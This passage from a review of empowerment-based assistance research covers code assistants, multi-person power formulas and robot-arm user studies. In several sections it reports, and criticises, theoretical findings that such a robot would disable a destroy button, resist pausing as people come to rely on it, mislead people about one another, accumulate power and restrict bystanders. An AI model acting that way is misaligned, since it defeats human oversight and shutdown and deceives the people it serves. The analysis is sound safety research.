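However, with a one-step horizon and a high discount factor, the helper stood at the hallway entrance and kept the leader out. The leader has fewer possible next moves in a narrow hallway than in an open room, so its score was higher outside. With a longer horizon, the hallway's cells count among the places the leader can reach from the room, so blocking the entrance lowers the score.

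Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran AvE on both tests, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door with horizons of two to five steps and left the hallway clear only with horizons of one or two, so it passed both tests only with a two-step horizon. They suspect this is because AvE's score in practice includes some of the assistant's own empowerment. The researchers could tell which horizons worked because they knew where the apple was, but a designer who doesn't know the user's goal would have to choose a horizon without that check.

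For larger environments, they used a simpler measure called immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from three chasers better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. The researchers suggest this was because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the chasers catch the leader only occasionally.

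These two results rely on more knowledge than a real helper would have. The researchers computed immediate choice from the leader's trained policy, which reflects what the leader wants. They suggest that a helper could estimate this policy by observing the leader, but they didn't test that in these experiments.

Immediate choice also falls when a person knows what they want. If Ben is equally likely to go through any of four doors, his immediate choice is 2 bits. If he goes through his favourite door 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, it is 0.24 bits. A helper could therefore raise Ben's immediate choice by making his favourite door less attractive, which would leave him worse off.

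### Training on the effects of a person's actions

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced simulation with an estimate learned from recorded interactions. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), makes the same kind of comparison as EELMA, the estimator that works from logs, but uses it to train an assistant. It repeats these steps:

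1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records what happens.
2. As in EELMA, the program trains two scoring functions, here to recognise states that came a random number of steps later. Both use the assistant's action, but only one uses the person's.
3. The difference between the two scores becomes the assistant's reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the assistant's policy.

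Suppose that after Ben presses a button, there is an 80 per cent chance he will later be in the corridor. An observer who didn't know what he pressed would put the chance at 20 per cent. His action made the outcome four times as likely, so the reward when he gets there is log2 4, or 2 bits.

On the gridworld from *AvE*, the two methods reached similar results with two blocks, though AvE learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random and much worse than ESR. The researchers then paired the assistants in Overcooked with simulated partners that had learned to cook by imitating human players. The table shows the average rewards.

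| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest reward in all three kitchens. The comparison with reward inference is less convincing, because that method did much worse than a random assistant in the Cramped Room and no better than one in the Coordination Ring. A stronger version might have beaten ESR. The experiments didn't include real people. ESR also has to observe every action the person takes, which is difficult outside a simulator.

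Myers and colleagues also present a theorem that connects their objective to the person's reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × the person's average reward

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. If the inequality holds, raising a person's effective empowerment guarantees them a certain minimum reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that γ is close to 1, and that where the person ends up in the long run doesn't depend on what they do now.

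Together, these assumptions mean that the theorem guarantees little. The total reward can't exceed 1, so with γ = 0.99, each step contributes at most about 0.01. Suppose one of two doors gets Ben to his goal three steps sooner. Choosing it is worth about 0.03 more to him, so with β = 1 he would choose it only 51 per cent of the time. As γ approaches 1, the difference in value approaches zero and his choice becomes random. His actions then have no lasting effect, so both his effective empowerment and the reward that the theorem guarantees approach zero. The evidence for ESR therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

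### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. A long suggestion may start well but then rest on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. They trained an assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. Their method, called Empower, prepares the training examples in four steps:

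1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40. The product is 0.85 after four tokens and 0.34 after five. Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.80 in their simulations, so the assistant would learn to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. The training set was 4,138 programs that a language model wrote for competition problems, and nobody had to rate the suggestions.

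The method works because a token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than its own entropy. If the next token is almost certain, the programmer loses very little influence by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable token may not matter. The assistant may stop at a variable name, even though choosing "i", "k" or "index" wouldn't change what the program does. A token can also be predictable for most programmers but wrong for one of them. If 95 per cent of programs round a price to two decimal places, the assistant will suggest two even to a programmer who needs four.

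In the simulations, another language model, Gemma 3, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion before writing up to 10 tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems it solved with each assistant.

| Assistant model | Trained with Empower | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
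| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

Empower roughly doubled the success rate. The paper's abstract gives an average increase of 192 per cent over an assistant trained on fixed lengths of text, but the full results give averages of about 90 to 120 per cent, depending on the baseline and the simulated programmer. The results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so Empower may have helped it or may just have got in its way less than the other assistants did. The programmer also couldn't change code it had already written, which made wrong suggestions more damaging than they would be in a real editor and so favoured a cautious assistant.

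A high acceptance rate didn't mean that an assistant was useful. When a larger Llama model acted as the programmer, it accepted 53.7 per cent of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens, but solved only 15.6 per cent of the problems. With Empower, it accepted 31.7 per cent of the suggestions and solved 28.2 per cent of the problems.

Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants. One assistant had been trained with Empower, and the other was an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens. After a pilot study, the researchers had lowered Empower's threshold to 1/16, which let the assistant learn to write past some of the less predictable tokens. Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015).

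Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333. People accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, or about 17 and 21 per person. They later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.91 with the other assistant. But Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so people may have deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from it.

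The difference in length also makes the preference hard to interpret. Participants may have liked Empower because it stopped at decisions or because it wrote less. Comparing it with an untrained assistant that wrote equally short suggestions would help separate these explanations. The paper doesn't report whether people solved more problems or finished sooner.

### The case for working out what the person wants

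In assistance games, by contrast, the assistant learns what the person is trying to do and helps with that. Most people who ask for help want something in particular, and their actions give evidence of what it is. An assistant that ignores this evidence will often help less than it could. If Ana is plainly looking for a hammer, the cart helps her more by bringing her one than by clearing a path to every tool in the workshop.

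Ellis and colleagues treat empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, in which empowerment stands in for the person's unknown reward. In practice, the choice between empowering the person and pursuing a guessed goal therefore depends on how much the assistant knows about the goal. Suppose the cart can either guess which tool Ana wants and fetch it, or clear a path to all the tools. Fetching the right tool saves her 10 steps, fetching the wrong one adds 10, and clearing the path saves 4 whichever tool she wants. If the cart's guess is right with probability p, fetching saves 10p − 10(1 − p) steps on average, which is more than clearing the path saves when p is above 0.7.

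AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant described earlier, had an enormous list of possible goals, which makes it the strongest recent evidence against the common objection that inferring goals works only with a short list. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated builder that imitated people, on structures it hadn't encountered in training. Without seeing the plan, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the structure.

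This doesn't remove the problem Du and colleagues found when the right goal was missing from the list. However long AssistanceZero's list was, every goal on it was a structure made of blocks. A user might instead want to practise building or leave space for a friend's house. The assistant might then finish the house quickly and leave the user less to do.

Empowerment fails in other ways. An assistant may provide options that nobody needs, like the useless switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, or stop short of the goal, like the copilot that hovered instead of landing. It can also discourage people from making commitments. In Myers and colleagues' example, a family decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' options would have a reason to oppose the decision.

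Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which makes sense. An assistant could help with a specific goal when the evidence for it is strong, and otherwise keep the user's options open. For example, when a user is standing next to a block that covers their goal, an assistant trying to increase the user's empowerment would move the block without needing a better guess at the goal. The designer would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and the assistant's confidence would have to be accurate. In the gridworld trials with two wrong candidate goals, an assistant that trusted its own probabilities could have become quite sure of a goal the user didn't have.

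### One partner and nobody else

The experiments mostly involve an assistant with a single partner. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a helper that distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers with different preferences. Random distribution left the consumers without what they wanted about 34 per cent of the time. The choice-based helper reduced this to about 8 per cent, as did a helper that knew their preferences. But each consumer wanted only two of the three kinds, so the helper rarely had to disappoint one to satisfy the other. Heitzig and Potham object that work on maximising empowerment doesn't say how to combine the interests of several people.

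The partners are also simple. They include a planner that walks straight to its goal, policies that stopped learning before the assistant's training began, and language models acting as programmers. Individual power relies on a model of a person that can be more detailed, for example by including what that person knows about the assistant's behaviour.

Finally, the reward usually leaves out everyone except the partner, which is why Yang and colleagues' assistants restricted bystanders. In the game of tag, the helpers protected the leader by getting in the chasers' way, and their reward did not include what the chasers could still do. That is fine in tag, but helpers with the same reward would also block people just trying to walk past.

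Robot navigation is an exception because the relevant empowerment is that of the people in the robot's path. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to reach its destination while maintaining the empowerment of the people around it. The robot reduced the time people needed to reach their destinations, and participants in a user study considered it more social than robots trained with other methods.

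## Balancing the options of several people

A designer who wants the cart to serve Ben as well as Ana can add Ben's options to its reward, but then needs a rule for combining Ben's score with Ana's. That rule determines whose options the cart favors when it can't improve both scores.

### Adding the scores together

Yang and colleagues tried the simplest rule, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment, with equal weights. They expected this not to solve the problem fully. They tested it on the 110 variations of the hallway grid. In 106 of these, the bystander had lost options when the assistant served only the user. With the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts (p < 0.001) and didn't change significantly in the other 48 per cent (p = 0.10).

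However, across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that served only the user, while the bystander's was significantly higher (p < 0.001 for both). In one layout that the researchers show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant acting at random. Yang and colleagues don't judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because that depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

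The comparison between the two assistants is better evidence than the 52 per cent figure, because noise alone could produce a roughly even split. The user's loss is puzzling, since in the original hallway the assistant could have left the exit clear without making the user worse off. The combined objective may have been harder to learn, or the assistant may have given up some of the user's options for a larger gain to the bystander.

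Yang and colleagues credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but "joint empowerment" has a different meaning there. It is the largest amount of information that all the agents' actions together could carry into the next state, as if the team were a single agent. The aim was to train teammates that react to each other instead of relying on habits. Agents with this kind of bonus learned faster and succeeded more often in cooperative tasks.

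When Ana's and Ben's outcomes don't affect each other, the two definitions give the same number. With the cart in the doorway, there are 128 × 2 = 256 combinations of outcomes, or 8 bits, and adding their individual totals of 7 bits and 1 bit also gives 8. Neither calculation reflects how the bits are divided between Ana and Ben.

### Why a sum can leave Ben shut in

The sum is 8 bits with the cart in the doorway, 4 + 3 = 7 beside the door, and 2 + 4 = 6 in the distant spot. A cart that maximises the sum therefore parks in the doorway, even though this leaves Ben only 1 bit. It behaves just like the cart with a penalty weight of 1. A larger fixed weight would still fail once Ana had enough to gain.

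The sum may have done better in the hallway grid because blocking the exit did not itself benefit the user, so even a small weight on the bystander was a reason to keep it open.

### Giving priority to whoever has least

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power I, the score built on attainable goals, in a way that makes each further bit count for less:

P = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × I)

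The exponent ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the score gives to people with little power. With ξ = 1, each person contributes one divided by the number of outcomes they can choose among, so someone with 1 bit adds 1/2 to the sum and someone with 7 bits adds 1/128. A smaller sum gives a higher P, so the cart gains most by helping whoever adds most to it.

| Where the cart parks | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Plain sum | P at ξ = 1 |
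|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the doorway | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Beside the door | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2.42 |
| Away from the door | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.68 |

The cart now parks beside the door. Giving Ana new tools wouldn't change this, because P cannot exceed ξ times the smallest individual score. With Ben at 1 bit, the doorway scores less than 1 no matter what Ana can do.

The result doesn't require a careful choice of ξ either, since the cart parks beside the door for any ξ above about 0.17. Below that, it takes the doorway, and as ξ approaches zero, P ranks the positions as the plain sum does. Even a very large ξ doesn't send the cart to the distant spot, because Ana would then have the least, at 2 bits. A penalty on Ben's losses produced the same compromise only for weights between 1.5 and 2.

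As with individual power, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Much the same conditions as before, applied to people instead of goals, imply that P depends only on the scores, not on who has them, and is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each person. The ranking also mustn't change when all the scores fall by the same number of bits, as they do if every goal takes everyone longer to reach. Each term must then be the score itself, an exponential that grows without limit, or an exponential that levels off, like the one in the formula. The logarithm again comes from additivity, which is required here only when there is one person.

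The paper excludes the first two kinds with either of two axioms. One requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. The other requires that some losses be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them. But another of the paper's axioms already excludes both kinds. It requires P to stay the same when someone with unlimited power joins the group, whereas under a plain sum that person would make the total infinite. Anyone defending the plain sum must therefore reject this axiom too.

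### What protects a person's last bit

A corollary guarantees that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers P, however much k other people with 1 bit each gain from it. This covers one other person when ξ = 1, three when ξ = 2, and seven when ξ = 3.

The guarantee can fail when there are more than two people. Suppose that Ana, Ben and a colleague, Carla, have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is 1.5, so P is −0.58. If the cart takes Ben's last bit and raises the others to 3 bits each, the sum is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25 and P rises to −0.32, so the cart would shut Ben in. To rule out such trades when there are a thousand other people, the designer would need a ξ of about 10.

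Ben is safer when the others are already well off, because their gains can then add less to the sum. If they start with 4 bits each, no gain to eight of them can make up for Ben losing his last bit, even with ξ = 1.

The same preference can seem too strong from Ana's side. With ξ = 1 and the cart in the doorway, an assistant would cut her from 7 bits to about 4.6 to raise Ben from 1 bit to 1.1. She would go from 128 outcomes to about 24, and he would gain the equivalent of a seventh of an outcome. The trade-offs are less drastic when the changes are smaller and the people have more similar numbers of options. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that taking one of a person's k options is acceptable if someone else with k options gains at least two, or someone with 2k options gains at least five.

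Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by comparing it to minimal individual rights, the idea in social choice theory that some matters are a person's own to decide, whatever others would gain. The comparison fits the corollary, but a right that can be overridden once a second person would benefit is weaker than what most people mean by a right.

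### Combining moments and chances

P describes a single moment. To compare plans, Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P over time, and then over the different ways in which things might turn out:

- T = −log2 of the sum, over future steps u, of γ^u × 2^(−η × P_u)
- L = −log2 of the expected value of 2^(−ρ × T)

Here γ is the robot's discount factor. The exponents η (eta) and ρ (rho) penalise unevenness over time and across chance outcomes, as ξ does between people. Suppose Ben is alone, all three exponents are 1 and there is no discounting. If he has 2 bits in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, T is 1. If he has none in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, the average is the same but T is −0.09. A plan certain to give a T of 2 has an L of 2, while one with an even chance of 0 or 4 has an L of 0.91. A robot that maximises L therefore avoids temporary lockouts and gambles.

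The order of these steps is a drawback if the goal is to prevent systematic restriction. Suppose that every day either Ana or Ben has 1 bit and the other has 4. P ignores names, so it is the same whether Ben always has the 1 bit or takes turns with Ana. L depends only on the values of P, so it is also the same in both cases, even though the difference would surely matter to Ben.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider combining each person's power over time first and comparing people afterwards. This can favour taking turns. For two days with ξ = 2 and the other exponents at 1, the long-term score is 0.66 if people take turns having less power and −0.02 if Ben always has less. With ξ = 1 the two scores are equal. Heitzig and Potham prefer the other order for practical reasons. It gives a learning program a reward it can use at each moment, it allows comparisons between generations, and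 economists who study growth and climate usually work that way.

The robot also chooses its actions partly at random. It picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × Q), where Q is the long-term score it expects after the action and β sets how strongly it favours higher scores. If Q takes the values of P in the table, a cart with β = 1 parks in the doorway 19 per cent of the time, beside the door 51 per cent and away from the door 30 per cent. With β = 5, these figures become 0.6, 92 and 7 per cent.

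The cart's choices are soft because the score almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized the score might do great damage to whatever it leaves out. But softness also means the cart sometimes does things it correctly predicts will be bad for Ben. At β = 5, it would still block his door about six times in every thousand parkings.

### Asking first, and keeping promises

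Heitzig and Potham work out what their objective would lead a robot to do in several toy models, most of them with one person. One result is that the robot asks for confirmation, as an earlier section described for a person who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time. The best number of requests rises with the error rate and then falls. With γ = 0.99, their formula gives no requests at an error rate of 0.5 per cent, one at 10 per cent and two at 30 per cent. At 48 per cent it gives one again, because at that rate people too often fail to confirm a command that was right.

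The robot would also make binding commitments. Suppose the cart has two unlabelled buttons, one to make it come and one to make it leave. Ben guesses right half the time, so with ζ = 2 and only these two goals, his individual power is log2(2 × 1/4), or −1 bit. If the cart labels the buttons and binds itself to obey them, his power rises to 1 bit. The cart can do this without information about which goal he has. As in the room with swapped labels, his empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

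The proof covers a single, perfectly rational person. It shows that the robot's best commitment is to the policy it would have followed anyway, since announcing that policy lets the person plan around it. In the 2025 version, the robot's incentive to commit came from the odd assumption that people always prepare for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say there that they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. The later version assumes only that people think the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out.

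### Allowing a pause but not a permanent shutdown

In another toy model, a person might have two buttons for switching the robot off, one that pauses it so the person can start it again and one that destroys it. A working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because the person can decide whether to use it. But the robot's help raises the person's power from x bits to y, and the person loses that help while the robot is off.

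Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually leave the pause button working but disable the button that destroys it, because its destruction would end its help for good. It may disable both if people are likely to pause it often or depend on it heavily. In their numerical example, with x = 90 and y = 100, the robot leaves the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11.

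There seems to be a mistake in the proof. By the definitions of P and L, each extra bit halves a person's term in the sum when ξ and η are 1. The proof instead raises the number of bits to a power, which makes the term fall much more slowly. With the objective as the paper defines it, the robot leaves the pause button working only if

γ × p × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

where p is the chance of a pause at each step. With 10 bits of help and γ = 0.99, p must be below about 0.1 per cent, not 9 per cent. With 3 bits of help the limit is about 14 per cent, and with 1 bit the robot always allows a pause. The general pattern survives, but the robot's willingness to be paused falls much faster as people come to rely on it.

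This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the objective will keep a helpful robot under control. With ten bits of help, the person can attain about a thousand times as many goals with the robot as without it, and people would most want the pause button to work when the robot is that helpful. A designer could protect the button separately, as with the off-switch in the discussion of impact penalties, but then the safety wouldn't come from the objective.

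### Misleading people about each other

Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other. Suppose that Ana and Ben each return shared tools only if they expect the other to do the same. If both are pessimistic, tools go missing and both can do less. A robot could raise both their scores by exaggerating to each how considerate the other is. Heitzig and Potham don't analyse this formally, but they suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts.

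The effects Heitzig and Potham list also include resisting shutdown, shifting power between people, and letting the robot gain more power than the people it helps. For instance, a robot that does research and shares every finding may be the only one able to use some of them. They reply that these effects occur only when aggregate human power rises as a result, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This isn't a strong reply, because the objection is that the score may leave out something important, which is also their own reason for choosing actions softly.

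Some other worries have better answers. To keep people from depending too much on the robot, a designer can make it plan as though it might break down or become corrupted at any step, so that leaving people helpless without it lowers its score. If ignoring what people want makes the robot less useful, the designer can weight goals by how likely people are to have them, which would bring the method closer to an ordinary assistance game.

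Their formula could also serve as a limit instead of a goal. The robot would help its own user as usual but avoid actions expected to reduce aggregate power in the long run. This would suit the cart, which is supposed to work for Ana, because a cart that maximises P treats her as just one of the people in the building.

As with individual power, a poor model of people or a poor list of goals could make this score misleading. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also expect difficulties over who counts as a person and how to compare populations of different sizes. One such difficulty follows from the formula. Each person adds a positive term to the sum, so P falls whenever someone joins the group. With only Ana to consider, P is 7 when the cart is in the doorway, but with Ben included, no cart position gets P above 2.42. If the cart could influence who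 counted, it would therefore have an incentive to discourage visitors.

### One person, a key and a door

In a learning test in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a robot and one simulated person share a small grid, with a locked door between the person and a goal cell. The robot doesn't know which cell the person wants, so every open cell counts as a possible goal. Only the robot can fetch the key and open the door.

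The robot first learned how a person with each possible goal would behave, then learned its own policy using the person's power as its reward. The researchers set ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β = 5. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and got out of the person's way.

The last step is encouraging, since a robot that opened the door and then stood in the doorway would have been no help. But the test doesn't cover fairness, because it involves only one person. P is then just ξ times that person's individual power, so the robot would have the same reason to open the door without the formula for combining people. Du and colleagues' assistant and Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper had already opened paths for a single partner without knowing the partner's goal.

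Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to work reliably with larger neural networks. They are less certain about the second, because the robot's reward depends on what people can do given the robot's policy, which keeps changing. A more useful test would put two people in the hallway grid and compare P with Yang and colleagues' plain sum, to see whether P protects the bystander and whether the user still loses reward.

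### Can everyone be in control at once?

Some losses of control are unavoidable because several people want to decide the same thing. Suppose one lamp lights the whole workshop, and Ana and Ben each have a switch that flips it. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ana decides whether the lamp is on, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. Ben has 1 bit if Ana leaves hers alone, but they can't both have 1 bit at once. If both flip their switches at random, knowing what one of them did doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so each has 0 bits of influence.

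There is a general limit of this kind. If two people choose independently, then

information from Ana's choice + information from Ben's choice ≤ information from both choices together ≤ log2(number of outcomes)

The first step holds because an observer who knows what Ana did learns at least as much about the outcome from Ben's choice as one who doesn't. The middle quantity can't exceed joint empowerment, which van der Heiden and colleagues define as the maximum of that quantity over all ways of acting.

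For the lamp, Ana and Ben therefore have 1 bit to share. One of them can have all of it, or they can take turns and have half a bit each on average. If the lamp lights only when both press, and each presses half the time, they have 0.31 bits each. Requiring agreement gives both a say, but they have less influence in total than if one of them decided alone.

An assistant can avoid the limit by adding outcomes that people don't have to share. If Ben has his own lamp over his bench, both can have 1 bit at the same time. A second door works the same way, as does a corridor wide enough that the cart doesn't block it. When an assistant can make a change like this, it should usually do so before weighing one person's options against another's.

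The limit also applies to people's control over the assistant. Van der Heiden and colleagues propose a bonus, transfer empowerment, for how much one agent's action could influence another's next action. It measures how the second agent would respond if the first varied its actions, so the agents don't have to keep varying them, as they do with Jaques and colleagues' bonus for actual influence. A cart with this bonus would learn to react to Ben, perhaps by moving when he approached the door. But if there are only two places to park and Ben's approach always determines which one the cart takes, Ana's instructions can't affect where it parks.

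The bonus also requires a calculation for every ordered pair of agents, which means 90 calculations for ten agents. Van der Heiden and colleagues therefore introduced joint empowerment as a substitute that needs less computation. It treats the team as one agent, so it can be high even if a single member makes all the decisions.

### What people can decide together

People can also do things as a group that none of them can do alone. If Ana and Ben could move a heavy workbench together, that option would add little to their individual power scores, because each score averages over everything the other person might be trying to do, and Ben will rarely be trying to move the bench when Ana is. An assistant could therefore score highly by keeping them in separate, well-equipped rooms. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could also calculate power for groups with shared goals,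 but they don't develop the idea.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from collective decisions instead. They ask which coalitions are decisive, meaning able to settle a decision on their own. They propose tracking the distribution of these coalitions, the size of the smallest ones and who is in them.

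For example, a workshop committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each set of three members. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people, so the three remaining people can decide something without an AI system's vote only if they all agree. Moon and Boudreaux describe the extreme case, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, and recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions.

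They also describe how people can lose control without losing votes when an AI system shapes the agenda. If a scheduling program picks two of ten proposed room plans for the committee to vote on, all five members still vote, but they can no longer choose the other eight plans.

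## Testing with human participants and in deployed assistants

Most of the people in the experiments so far were simulated, and did not lose patience with an agent or worry about what it might do next. To learn how an agent affects real people, evaluators have to measure what people can do when the agent is present and, separately, how much control they feel they have. In the Lunar Lander study, for example, players' comments suggested a loss of control that the landing rate alone would not have shown.

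### Giving people goals

The most direct way to test what people can do is to assign them goals at random from a prepared list and record how often each person succeeds with the agent and with the reference policy. The assignment is random because people who choose their own goals tend to pick ones they expect to reach.

Suppose Ben has four possible goals: finish a piece at his bench, fetch glue from his shelf, get to the corridor, and collect a delivery outside. With the cart parked well away, he succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time. With the cart in the doorway, he still succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the bench and the shelf, but only 10 per cent at the other two. His individual power, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, falls from 1.70 bits to 0.71. If he only wanted to use his bench and shelf that day, his recorded success rate on the goals he chose would be 90 per cent either way.

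Bystanders in such a test need their own goals, or the evaluator will learn only how well the agent serves its user. The two robot studies described next asked only users about their control, so they can't show what happens to anyone else.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to steer a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. The program combined the person's direction with its own, which was a straight line to the object:

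direction of movement = α × the robot's direction + (1 − α) × the person's direction

The person steers alone at α = 0, and the robot steers alone at α = 1. The joystick still sets the speed, and the arm stops if the person lets go.

Each person made five pairs of attempts at grasping a small can, without knowing the value of α. After each pair, they said which attempt had involved more assistance. They also rated the second attempt on four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Ratings on all four fell as α rose. The differences were statistically significant between most levels of α, but not between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. More than half of the people answered correctly when α differed by at least 0.2 between the two attempts, but most missed a difference of 0.1.

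More assistance also shortened the paths. Across the 120 ratings, the correlation between felt control and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a less efficient route. Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between felt control and performance. But α affects both felt control and path length, and raising it shortens the path almost by definition because the robot always heads straight for the can. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people at the same level of assistance felt more in control when they took a longer route. In some attempts with high assistance, the path was close to the shortest possible and the average rating was still above neutral.

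The ratings also can't show what else people could have done with the arm, because everyone was reaching for the same can as the robot. Under the formula, if the two commands have equal strength and α is 0.5 or more, no joystick movement can take the arm away from the can, because the robot's part at least cancels the person's attempt to back off. At α = 0.75, pushing sideways moves the arm only about 18 degrees off the robot's course. People who wanted the can might never notice these limits, which would be immediately obvious to anyone who wanted the glue behind them.

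Collier and colleagues propose monitoring felt control with the angle between the direction the person pushes and the direction the arm moves. They base this on the comparator model, a theory that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. Large angles tended to go with low ratings. But the angle is zero whenever the person and the robot have the same goal. At α = 1, someone pushing straight towards the can would see the arm move exactly as they wished but have no influence on its direction. The angle may help to estimate the feeling of control, but it can't replace a test with goals the robot doesn't predict.

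### What people chose when they could set the assistance

In the second part of the study, participants could change α with a dial at any time. They made 192 attempts to grasp a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the researchers told them that speed didn't matter. If people wanted only the best performance, they should have turned the dial up to full assistance.

The average α was near 1 in only 20.3 per cent of attempts and at or near 0.5 in 53.6 per cent. People chose to steer entirely alone in only 4.7 per cent. However, the dial always started at 0.5, and participants left it unchanged during the task in two thirds of attempts. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the choices and suspect that using the dial took too much attention. The result is therefore weak evidence that people prefer a middle level. Starting the dial at a random position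 would help to distinguish a preference for the middle from a reluctance to adjust the dial.

They also cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. This study is better evidence than the newer one that performance and preference can diverge, partly because its participants had a practical need for such a device. Most of the 24 people in the newer study were under 31, and its researchers warn against applying their findings directly to disabled users.

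### Household robots and who gives the orders

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) investigated whether it matters who controls a robot, as well as how independently it acts. They showed 21 people a video of a household robot and described four ways of running it. For each version, participants answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how much control they would have. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts for someone who has not said they trust outside operators.

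| How the robot works | Does it act on its own? | Is a third party involved? | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | No | No | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it | Yes | Yes, the manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A hired professional controls it remotely | No | Yes, the operator | 1.4 |

Involving a third party lowered the rating by 2.0 points for a robot that doesn't act on its own. Acting on its own lowered the rating by 0.9 points for a robot without a third party. Trust in the third party added back 1.25 points, which would make the professionally operated robot's rating about equal to that of the one the user teaches.

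Yang, Patel and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. The user-taught robot was rated higher, at 2.5 compared with 1.5, but 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale. As the robot was described, users could also take over with a controller if they didn't like what it was doing. The higher rating may come from this override rather than from the teaching, and a study that offered the same override with every robot could test this.

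Participants then ranked the four robots for tasks with different risks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred one of the two autonomous robots, despite the lower ratings for control. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly preferred to control the robot themselves, and the manufacturer's autonomous robot came last. For playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding a dog, many wanted a person in control, even if that person was someone else.

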